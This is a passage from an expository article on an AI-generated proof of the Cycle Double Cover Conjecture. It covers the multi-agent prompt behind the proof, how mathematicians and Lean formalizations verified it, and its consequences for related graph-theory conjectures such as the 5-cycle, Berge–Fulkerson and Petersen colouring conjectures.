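Bloom suspects that people gave up one step too early. He thinks a mathematician might try the natural labelling, see the linear algebra fail and conclude that the problem was too hard for such a simple method, whereas "the AI does not get discouraged and keeps trying small variations". The mathematics is consistent with this. The simplest labelling uses the same potential at every vertex and, as we saw with the right-hand sides, works only if the flow is a 3-edge-colouring. Letting the potentials vary gives a system with as many equations as unknowns and no obvious reason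 to have a solution. But a computer test of a few flows on the Petersen graph would have found a solution every time, which would have suggested the theorem. The harder part was probably seeing the system as promising enough to write down.

Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, gave Scientific American a different explanation. Experts and students may spend less time on a problem once it has a reputation for being hard, so the reputation persists. He expects language models to find more easy solutions to supposedly hard problems. His explanation is less convincing for the Cycle Double Cover Conjecture, because mathematicians were still publishing papers on it in 2026, including one that narrowed down what a smallest counterexample could look like.

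Earlier researchers had also used flows. Kintali mentions a 1996 paper by Zhang on 4-flows and double covers, and a 2009 paper in which Xie and Zhang obtained double covers from pairs of integer flows that met extra conditions. The new proof needs only one flow, which can be any nowhere-zero Γ-flow.

Bloom compares the result with OpenAI's disproof of the unit distance conjecture a few weeks earlier. That conjecture was also a well-known problem that turned out to need no big new theory. He expects AI systems to settle more such problems, but thinks these are probably a small share of all open problems and that nobody can tell in advance which ones they are.

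### The prompt and the run

OpenAI announced the proof on 10 July 2026, the day after the public release of GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra, according to Spencer's *AI solves 50 year old maths problem … in one hour!* OpenAI's paper states that the proof is entirely the model's work and that OpenAI used Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol to write it up. The Decoder reports that the run took just under an hour, with 64 agents working in parallel.

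OpenAI also published the full prompt, in which it asked for a proof for every bridgeless graph without loops and told the model to assume that such a proof exists. This settled whether to look for a proof or a counterexample. It also ruled out answering that the conjecture is open, which OpenAI forbade in a separate sentence. OpenAI listed other results that would not count, such as proofs for special classes of graphs, computer checks up to a fixed size and reductions to another unproved conjecture.

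Most of the prompt is about managing the agents. One root agent directed up to 64 others, and OpenAI told it not to assign fixed numbers of them to fixed strategies. It had to start with very different approaches, including flows, embeddings and structural induction, and withhold from most agents which approach currently looked best. It also had to record the approaches, grouped by mathematical idea, and move agents away from any group that grew too large. Ideas could pass between groups only after each group had developed its own approach far enough to expose its strengths and gaps.

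Two of the warnings closely fit the eventual proof. OpenAI told the agents that reducing the conjecture to a lemma just as strong did not bring them close to a proof unless they also had a new proof of that lemma. Finding suitable label pairs is this kind of problem, since it is at least as hard as finding a double cover. OpenAI also told the root agent to reject claims that an unproved "global compatibility statement" was routine. Lemma 2.2 is the finished proof's global compatibility statement, and OpenAI's paper proves it in full.

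The agents could search the web only for ordinary background and standard named theorems, such as the 8-flow theorem. They were not allowed to look for a solution to the conjecture or check whether it was open. Other agents tried to find mistakes in every candidate proof, such as circular use of a statement equivalent to the conjecture.

In its prompt, OpenAI asked for the strongest proved result and its remaining gap if no complete proof survived, but elsewhere it forbade returning a partial result. It also told the model to spend at least eight hours before considering returning or giving up, but the model returned after about one. Sutherland regards most of the prompt as scaffolding to make the model put in the necessary effort.

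The hour is the length of one successful run and doesn't measure how often such runs fail. Bloom points out that AI companies try many open problems at once and report only their successes.

### How mathematicians checked the proof

Carmesin, a graph theorist who helped verify the result, wrote in July 2026 that "yes, the proof is correct". By then, several people had checked the argument by rewriting it and by having a computer verify it.

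Geelen's notes, dated 20 July, are a useful check because his labels and final count differ from OpenAI's, so a mistake specific to OpenAI's offsets or its use of dual spaces would not have carried over. He wrote them to clarify the proof to himself and says they offer no new insights. Oum's version, dated 4 August, is for advanced undergraduates and proves more of the background. It assumes only Fleischner's splitting lemma and the tree-packing theorem, so a reader does not have to take the 8-flow theorem on trust. Hušek and Šámal derived the equations again from drawings on surfaces and then used them to prove new theorems.

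The computer checks use Lean, a proof assistant that accepts a proof written in a formal language only if every step follows from the rules of logic and the stated assumptions. Carmesin lists three independent Lean versions. Krystal Guo formalized the core argument, Carmesin produced another version with Vaibhav Bajpai and Utku Okur, and OpenAI published its own in a repository called cdc-lean. Weisstein, in *Cycle Double Cover Conjecture*, describes OpenAI's version as covering all finite bridgeless multigraphs without loops. This is the full statement from the prompt, not only the cubic case.

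A formal proof of the full statement must either prove or assume the results that OpenAI's paper cites without proof, most importantly the 8-flow theorem. If a Lean proof assumes such a result, the assumption appears either in the statement of the final theorem or in the list of axioms that Lean can print for it. Assuming the 8-flow theorem would barely weaken the case for the conjecture, because published proofs of it have existed since the 1970s. The conversion of the flow into label pairs was the step that most needed checking.

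As Spencer notes, people still have to confirm that the formal statement means the same as the conjecture. The definition of a cycle matters most, because the theorem would be trivial if a cycle could go along an edge and straight back, as in the false proof from Zhang's book. The definition in OpenAI's prompt excludes such walks, and the formal definition must too. Checking a few definitions takes much less work than checking the whole proof.

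## What else follows and where the method stops

OpenAI's construction gives more than a list of cycles. It sorts the cycles into eight even subgraphs, one for each element of Γ, and these stay even when we shrink the rings from the reduction. Oum therefore states a stronger theorem:

**8-cycle theorem.** Every bridgeless graph has an 8-cycle double cover.

The Petersen graph needs five, so the smallest number that works for every bridgeless graph is 5, 6, 7 or 8.

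### Computing a cover

We can carry out every step of the proof in polynomial time, which means that the running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the size of the graph. For a bridgeless graph with m edges and no loops, the steps are:

1. Replace the vertices with rings, which gives a cubic graph H with 2m vertices and 3m edges.
2. Contract one edge of a 2-edge cut in H, and repeat until no such cut is left. Testing every pair of edges is enough to find the cuts.
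3. Double the remaining edges and find three spanning trees with no edge in common. Edmonds's matroid partition algorithm does this in polynomial time.
4. Turn the trees into three even subgraphs, read off the flow values, and restore the contracted edges in reverse order.
5. Solve the gluing system by Gaussian elimination.
6. Collect the edges that carry each label, shrink the rings and split what remains into cycles.

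The gluing system for H has 9m equations and 9m unknown bits, and Oum's version has 6m of each. For a graph with 1,000 edges, solving Oum's version by elimination takes at most about 6,000³, or 2 × 10¹¹, single-bit operations, which a laptop can do in minutes.

Asking for four even subgraphs instead of eight makes the problem much harder. A cubic graph has a double cover by four even subgraphs exactly when it is 3-edge-colourable, and Ian Holyer proved in 1981 that deciding this is NP-complete. A polynomial-time method for deciding whether such a cover exists would therefore show that P = NP.

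### Counting the covers

The construction works for every nowhere-zero Γ-flow, so a graph with many flows has many covers. Hušek and Šámal use this to prove three lower bounds on the number of covers for cubic graphs with n vertices. The girth of a graph is the length of its shortest cycle.

| Cubic graphs | What they count | Lower bound |
|---|---|---|
| 3-edge-connected | Covers by eight labelled even subgraphs | 2^(n/2+2) |
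| 2-edge-connected and 3-edge-colourable | Cycle double covers | 2^(n/2−1) |
| 3-edge-connected with girth at least 16 | Cycle double covers | 2^(cn) for some c > 0 |

The first bound uses a theorem by DeVos, Langhede, Mohar and Šámal that a 3-edge-connected cubic graph has at least 2^(n/2−1) nowhere-zero Γ-flows. Each flow has at least eight solutions, and different solutions give different labelled covers, so there are at least 8 × 2^(n/2−1) = 2^(n/2+2) labelled covers. For K4 this bound is 16, far below the true number, 2,016. We can label the four triangles in 8 × 7 × 6 × 5 = 1,680 ways and the three cycles of length four in 8 × 7 × 6 = 336 ways.

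Hušek and Šámal also give a short proof of a weaker lower bound on the number of flows. In any nowhere-zero Γ-flow on a connected cubic graph with n vertices, the least common nonzero value z occurs on at most one seventh of the 3n/2 edges, so at least 9n/7 edges have other values. A maximal forest among these edges has at most n − 1 edges, and each edge outside it doubles the number of even subgraphs, so there are at least 2^(2n/7+1) of them. Adding z to the flow on every edge of one of these subgraphs gives a nowhere-zero flow, because none of those edges has value z, and different subgraphs give different flows.

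For 3-edge-colourable graphs, we use the two-bit system, which always has a solution and consists of 3n equations in 3.5n unknown bits. We count the solutions by finding the annihilators. Each nonzero two-bit flow value is orthogonal to only one nonzero vector, which we get by swapping the flow value's bits. If an annihilator is nonzero on one edge at a vertex, it must be nonzero on a second edge there to make the sum zero. Those two vectors differ, so the third is nonzero too. In a connected graph, an annihilator is therefore zero everywhere or nonzero everywhere, so there are only two. This leaves 3n − 1 independent equations and 2^(n/2+1) solutions. Adding one of the four two-bit vectors to every potential does not change the cycles, so there are at least 2^(n/2−1) different cycle double covers.

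This bound is exact for K4, which has n = 4 and exactly two covers. It is also exact for the other Klee graphs, which we get from K4 by repeatedly replacing a vertex with a triangle. Hušek and Šámal conjecture that the bound holds for every 2-edge-connected cubic graph, but they have not proved it for snarks.

The third bound applies to some snarks, because snarks can have arbitrarily large girth. It starts from the 2^(n/2+2) labelled covers and limits how many can come from the same set of c cycles. We can label the three cycles at one vertex in at most 8 × 7 × 6 ways, then label the rest by following a spanning tree. Each new vertex has at most one unlabelled cycle, and that cycle shares edges with two cycles that already have different labels, so it has at most six possible labels. The set therefore has at most 336 × 6^(c−3) labellings. If every cycle has at least g edges, then c is at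 most 3n/g, because the lengths add up to 3n. Dividing the number of labelled covers by the maximum number of labellings gives a lower bound on the number of different covers. This bound grows exponentially if g is greater than 6 log₂ 6, or about 15.5, though at girth 16 it doubles only about every 65 vertices. With the weaker bound on flows, the same argument needs a girth of at least 28.

### Older theorems that now apply

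Several earlier results depend on the Cycle Double Cover Conjecture, or on a particular graph having a double cover. One consequence of the proof is that every connected bridgeless cubic graph has a strong embedding, which is a drawing on a surface in which every face is a disc bordered by a cycle. We get this embedding by gluing discs to the cycles of a double cover, as before.

The proof also settles Adrian Bondy's conjecture that every 2-connected cubic graph with n vertices and no parallel edges, except K4, has a double cover by at most n/2 cycles. (A graph is 2-connected if deleting any one vertex leaves it connected.) Lai, Yu and Zhang had proved in 1994 that such a graph has a double cover this small if it has any double cover. For the Petersen graph, n/2 is 5, so its cover by six pentagons has one cycle too many, but the cover from the same flow has exactly five. K4 is an exception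 because n/2 is 2, and two cycles of length at most four cannot cover its six edges twice.

A third result extends the theorem beyond graphs. A binary matroid is a list of vectors of bits, and its cycles are the sets of vectors that add up to zero. To turn a graph into a binary matroid, we represent each edge by a vector with a 1 for each of its two ends. The vectors for a set of edges then add up to zero exactly when the edges form an even subgraph. The counterpart of a bridge is a coloop, a vector that belongs to no cycle.

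The dual Fano matroid has no coloops, but it also has no double cover. Its seven elements correspond to the points of the Fano plane, and its seven nonempty cycles are the complements of the lines. Each of these cycles has four elements, but a double cover would include each of the seven elements twice, for a total of 14, which is not a multiple of four. The same count ruled out double covers of a snark by the subgraphs C_r. In 1989, Jamshy and Tarsi proved that the Cycle Double Cover Conjecture implies that every binary matroid with no coloops has a double cover, provided that deleting and contracting elements cannot turn it into the dual Fano matroid. With OpenAI's proof, this generalization of the conjecture is now a theorem.

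The bound of eight does not extend in the same way. The cuts of a graph are also the cycles of a binary matroid, and this matroid satisfies both conditions if the graph has no loops. In the complete graph K_n, the n cuts that each separate one vertex from the rest together contain every edge twice. Oum cites a theorem by Linial, Meshulam and Tarsi that fewer than n cuts cannot do this when n is at least 5. A double cover of K_9 by cuts therefore needs nine cuts, and larger complete graphs need more.

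### Sabidussi's compatibility conjecture

In July 2026, another AI-assisted proof settled a related conjecture by Gert Sabidussi about Euler tours, which are closed walks that use every edge of a graph exactly once. Sabidussi conjectured that if every vertex has even degree of at least four, then for any Euler tour, we can split the edges into cycles so that no cycle contains two edges that are consecutive in the tour. The conjecture excludes vertices of degree two because a cycle through such a vertex has to use both of its edges, which are consecutive in the tour.

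Ulyanov (2026), in *Graph Puzzles III.1*, proves the stronger statement that we can colour the edges with four colours so that consecutive edges of the tour have different colours and each colour forms an even subgraph. Splitting these four subgraphs gives the cycles. Ulyanov attributes the proof essentially to GPT-5.6 Pro, which found it after two rounds of a prompt similar to OpenAI's and a couple of hints. He also published a Lean version.

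The proof colours the edges with the four two-bit vectors and does not use the gluing system. Each vertex v has an unknown nonzero two-bit vector t_v, which determines how the colour changes each time the tour passes through v. The changes are never 00, and at each vertex they add up to 00, so the colours agree when the tour returns to its start. The colours of the edges at each vertex also add up to 00, so every colour occurs an even number of times there if 11 does. Requiring 11 to occur an even number of times gives one equation for each vertex, but the equation is quadratic because it contains products of bits from different vertices.

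Ulyanov uses the Chevalley–Warning theorem because the criterion for linear systems does not apply to quadratic equations. Over F_2, the theorem guarantees that a system of polynomial equations has an even number of solutions if the degrees of the equations add up to less than the number of unknowns. If we allow t_v = 00 as well, a graph with n vertices has 2n unknown bits and n quadratic equations. The equations add up to 0 = 0, so we can drop one. The remaining degrees add up to at most 2(n − 1), which is less than 2n, so the number of solutions is even.

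We still need a solution in which no t_v is 00. Let N(S) be the number of solutions in which t_v is nonzero exactly for the vertices in a set S. If S is empty, the only solution is zero everywhere, so N(S) = 1. For any other S, setting the vectors outside S to 00 makes their equations hold, and by the same count of degrees, the values of N over all subsets of S add up to an even number. S has an odd number of proper subsets, so if N is odd for each of them, N(S) is odd too. By induction, N is odd for the set of all vertices, so the solution we need exists.

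Ulyanov also derives that every cubic graph with a dominating cycle C has a double cover by five even subgraphs, one of which is C. A cycle is dominating if every edge of the graph has at least one end on it. Deleting the edges of C leaves stars with three edges, whose outer ends lie on C, and single edges between vertices of C. Contracting each of these pieces to a point turns C into an Euler tour of a graph whose vertices have degree four or six. We then colour the edges of C with four colours as in the theorem. Each colour appears at either none or two of a piece's vertices on C, and if it appears at two, we connect them through the piece. This gives four even subgraphs that together contain every edge of C once and every other edge twice, so adding C completes the cover.

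The second cover found earlier for the Petersen graph has this form. The cycle labelled 001 has nine edges and misses only the vertex w2, so it is dominating. In order from u4u0, its edges also lie on the cycles labelled 000, 010, 111, 000, 101, 010, 000, 111 and 101. No two consecutive labels are equal, and the last differs from the first.

### Why five is harder than eight

Myriam Preissmann and Uldis Celmins conjectured in the 1980s that five even subgraphs are enough to double cover every bridgeless graph. Zhou and Wang still described this as a conjecture in October 2026, in *Covering Bridgeless Claw-Free Cubic Graphs with Perfect Matchings*. Hušek and Šámal show exactly which conditions a Γ-flow must satisfy to produce such a cover.

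We can relabel any cover by five even subgraphs so that its labels are 000, 001, 010, 011 and 100. Let F be the set of edges whose flow value begins with 1, M the set of edges with flow value 100, and Z the set of vertices that meet an edge of M.

A nowhere-zero Γ-flow on a cubic graph comes from a double cover with these five labels exactly when every component that remains after deleting the edges of F contains an even number of vertices of Z.

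Hušek and Šámal prove this with linear equations, but we can also see it directly. Only one of the five labels begins with 1, so an edge carries the label 100 exactly when it belongs to F. The other label of an edge e in F is then 100 + f(e), which is 000 exactly when e belongs to M. Let P be the set of edges outside F that carry the label 000. Together, M and P form the even subgraph with label 000. No two edges of M share a vertex, so P has odd degree at the vertices of Z and even degree at all the others. Every component has an even number of vertices of odd degree, so it contains an even number of vertices of Z.

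Conversely, suppose every component contains an even number of vertices of Z. We pair up these vertices within each component, connect each pair by a path outside F, and let P be the set of edges on an odd number of these paths. Each edge e in P gets the pair {000, f(e)}, and each edge outside both F and P gets the other two labels that begin with 0. At a vertex not on F, the flow values are 001, 010 and 011, and P contains none or two of the edges, so the pairs form a triangle. At a vertex on F, the two edges of F determine which pair the third edge needs. This pair contains 000 exactly when the vertex is in Z, which is also when the third edge is in P. The pairs therefore fit at every vertex.

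The regular flow on the Petersen graph fails this test. F is the cycle u2–u3–u4–w4–w1–w3–w0–w2, and M consists of u2u3 and u4w4. Deleting F leaves the edge u3w3 as a separate component, and only one of its ends, u3, belongs to Z. But the same flow produced a cover with the five labels 000, 001, 010, 101 and 111. We can detect this cover by replacing the first bit with the sum of the first and third bits, and 100 with 001. F is then the nine-edge cycle, and every component contains either zero or two vertices of Z. In general, we can replace the first bit with any of the seven dot products r·f(e) for a nonzero r, so each flow has seven chances to pass.

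Some flows fail all seven. Label the faces of a cube with 000 (top), 001 (north), 010 (bottom), 011 (east), 100 (south) and 101 (west), and give each edge the sum of the labels of its two faces. One solution of the gluing system gives back the six faces. Any other solution differs from it by a vector at each vertex, and along each edge e this vector either stays the same or changes by f(e). Going round a face, the changes must add up to 000. On four of the faces, this leaves only one possible set of edges where the vector can change:

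| Face | Flow values on its edges | Only nonempty set that adds up to 000 |
|---|---|---|
| Bottom | North 011, west 111, south 110, east 001 | West, south, east |
| North | Top 001, west 100, bottom 011, east 010 | Top, bottom, east |
| Top | North 001, west 101, south 100, east 011 | North, west, south |
| West | Top 101, north 100, bottom 111, south 001 | Top, north, south |

The first row rules out a change on the edge between the bottom and north faces. The second row then rules out a change on any edge of the north face, including the one it shares with the top face. The third row does the same for the top face, the fourth for the west face, and the first, applied again, for the bottom face. Only the edge between the south and east faces is left, and the vector cannot change on just one edge of a face. The system therefore has only eight solutions, and each gives the six faces six different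 labels.

The cube does have covers by fewer even subgraphs, because it is 3-edge-colourable, but they come from other flows. OpenAI's proof works with any flow, because the gluing system has a solution for every one. To prove the 5-cycle conjecture this way, we would need to show that every bridgeless cubic graph has at least one flow that satisfies the parity condition. Hušek and Šámal point out that this is equivalent to the conjecture itself.

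Jaeger's Petersen coloring conjecture, which would have implied the Cycle Double Cover Conjecture, was disproved in the summer of 2026. In 1988, Jaeger conjectured that we can map the edges of any bridgeless cubic graph to the edges of the Petersen graph so that the three edges at each vertex go to the three edges at some vertex. The edges that map to an even subgraph would then form an even subgraph. The Petersen graph has a double cover by five even subgraphs, called a 5-cycle double cover, so every bridgeless cubic graph would have one too. In July, an account on X posted a counterexample with 68 vertices, credited to GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra. Goedgebeur, Jooken and colleagues (2026), in *Disproving the Petersen Coloring Conjecture*, reduced this to 52 vertices with a proof that does not need a computer, and showed that no counterexample has fewer than 40. They also checked by computer that their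 two 52-vertex graphs and the three larger counterexamples all have 5-cycle double covers. These graphs therefore do not disprove the 5-cycle double cover conjecture, but it can no longer be proved by proving Jaeger's conjecture.

### Perfect matchings

Jaeger's conjecture would also have implied the Berge–Fulkerson conjecture that every bridgeless cubic graph has six perfect matchings that together contain every edge exactly twice. A perfect matching is a set of edges that meets every vertex exactly once. Its complement in a cubic graph has degree two at every vertex, so the six complements are even subgraphs that together cover every edge four times. This is the form mentioned earlier, with six even subgraphs instead of the seven subgraphs C_r.

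The flow does not give a way to do without that one subgraph. At each vertex, exactly one nonzero vector r is orthogonal to all three flow values, so one of the seven subgraphs misses the vertex. The six subgraphs in a Berge–Fulkerson cover must all visit every vertex. Leaving out one C_r would give six such subgraphs only if that C_r missed every vertex. It would then be empty, and the flow would be a 3-edge-colouring. The subgraphs from the gluing system have the same defect. In the covers of the Petersen graph that we found, none of the cycles visits all ten vertices.

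Magalhães Júnior and Silva (2026), in *On some perfect matching conjectures in infinite, cubic, bridgeless graphs*, describe the conjecture as open since 1971. *A tris of perfect matchings in bridgeless claw-free cubic graphs* (September 2026) still lists it as a conjecture, along with Berge's version, which says that five perfect matchings are enough to cover every edge. Giuseppe Mazzuoccolo proved that the two are equivalent. A much weaker consequence, that some three perfect matchings have no edge common to all three, is also still a conjecture.

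Hakobyan and Mkrtchyan proved in 2019 that the 5-cycle conjecture holds exactly when every bridgeless claw-free cubic graph has four perfect matchings that together contain all its edges. A graph is claw-free if no vertex has three neighbours with no edges between them. Zhou and Wang show that five perfect matchings are always enough for these graphs, and that four can always be chosen to contain at least 299/315 of the edges, or about 95%.

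### Orientable covers

Dan Archdeacon and Jaeger conjectured that every bridgeless graph has an orientable cover by five even subgraphs. Their conjecture implies Tutte's 5-flow conjecture. Suppose the subgraphs are numbered from 1 to 5 and we send i units of flow round the cycles of subgraph i in their given directions. If subgraphs i and j meet on an edge, their cycles run in opposite directions there, so the flow on that edge is i − j or j − i, which is not zero modulo 5. Tutte's group-flow theorem then gives the graph a nowhere-zero 5-flow. In October 2026, *Integer Flows on Cyclic Covers of Graphs* (2026) still gave Seymour's 6-flow theorem as the best general result, so both conjectures are open.

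The bits ε_e can record directions, which OpenAI's labels cannot do because every vector in Γ is its own negative. A cover is orientable exactly when we can make all these bits 1 by reversing the order of the edges at some vertices. If c_v is 1 at the vertices we reverse and 0 elsewhere, the condition is ε_e = 1 + c_u + c_v for every edge e = uv. Substituting this into the gluing system keeps it linear but replaces the 3n/2 unknown bits with n, which leaves 4.5n equations in only 4n unknowns.

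It also has more annihilators, because the unknown c_v cancels whenever the three products η_e·f(e) at v add up to 0, even if they are not all 0. The vertex parity lemma needs every product to be 0, so it no longer applies, and the right-hand sides may add up to 1.

### Graphs that are not cubic

The reduction to cubic graphs preserves double covers but can destroy other properties. The strong embedding conjecture is that every 2-connected graph has a strong embedding on some surface. *Strong Embeddings of Regular Graphs with Prescribed Automorphism Groups* (2026) notes that a double cover of a non-cubic graph may fail to give such an embedding. One example is the graph with two vertices joined by four parallel edges, e1 to e4. One of its double covers uses the cycle e1e2 twice and the cycle e3e4 twice. Gluing a disc along each cycle every time it is used gives two spheres that touch at both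 vertices, which is not a surface. The cycles e1e2, e2e3, e3e4 and e4e1 also form a double cover, and their discs form a single sphere.

Carmesin calls a space of the first kind a pseudosurface. We get one by taking one or more closed surfaces and gluing together finitely many points. OpenAI's theorem implies that every bridgeless graph can be drawn on a pseudosurface so that every face is a disc bounded by a cycle. To get a surface from the reduction, we would need a cover of the cubic graph H in which every ring is one of the cycles and every other cycle passes through each ring at most once. We could then shrink the disc inside each ring to a point without damaging the surface or the other cycles. No equation in the gluing system enforces either condition.

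A similar obstacle arises for Bondy's conjecture on general graphs. He predicted that every 2-edge-connected graph with n vertices and no parallel edges has a double cover by at most n − 1 cycles. No smaller bound works for the complete graph K_n. Each vertex of K_n has n − 1 edges, and a double cover uses each of them twice, for a total of 2(n − 1) uses. Each cycle through the vertex accounts for two of these uses, so at least n − 1 cycles must pass through it.

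The bound for cubic graphs is too weak to give this result. The ring construction turns K5 into a cubic graph with 20 vertices, and Lai, Yu and Zhang's theorem allows up to ten cycles for that graph. Bondy's conjecture allows only four for K5, and shrinking the rings may split some of the ten cycles into several. In August 2026, Oum still listed both Bondy's general conjecture and the strong embedding conjecture as open.
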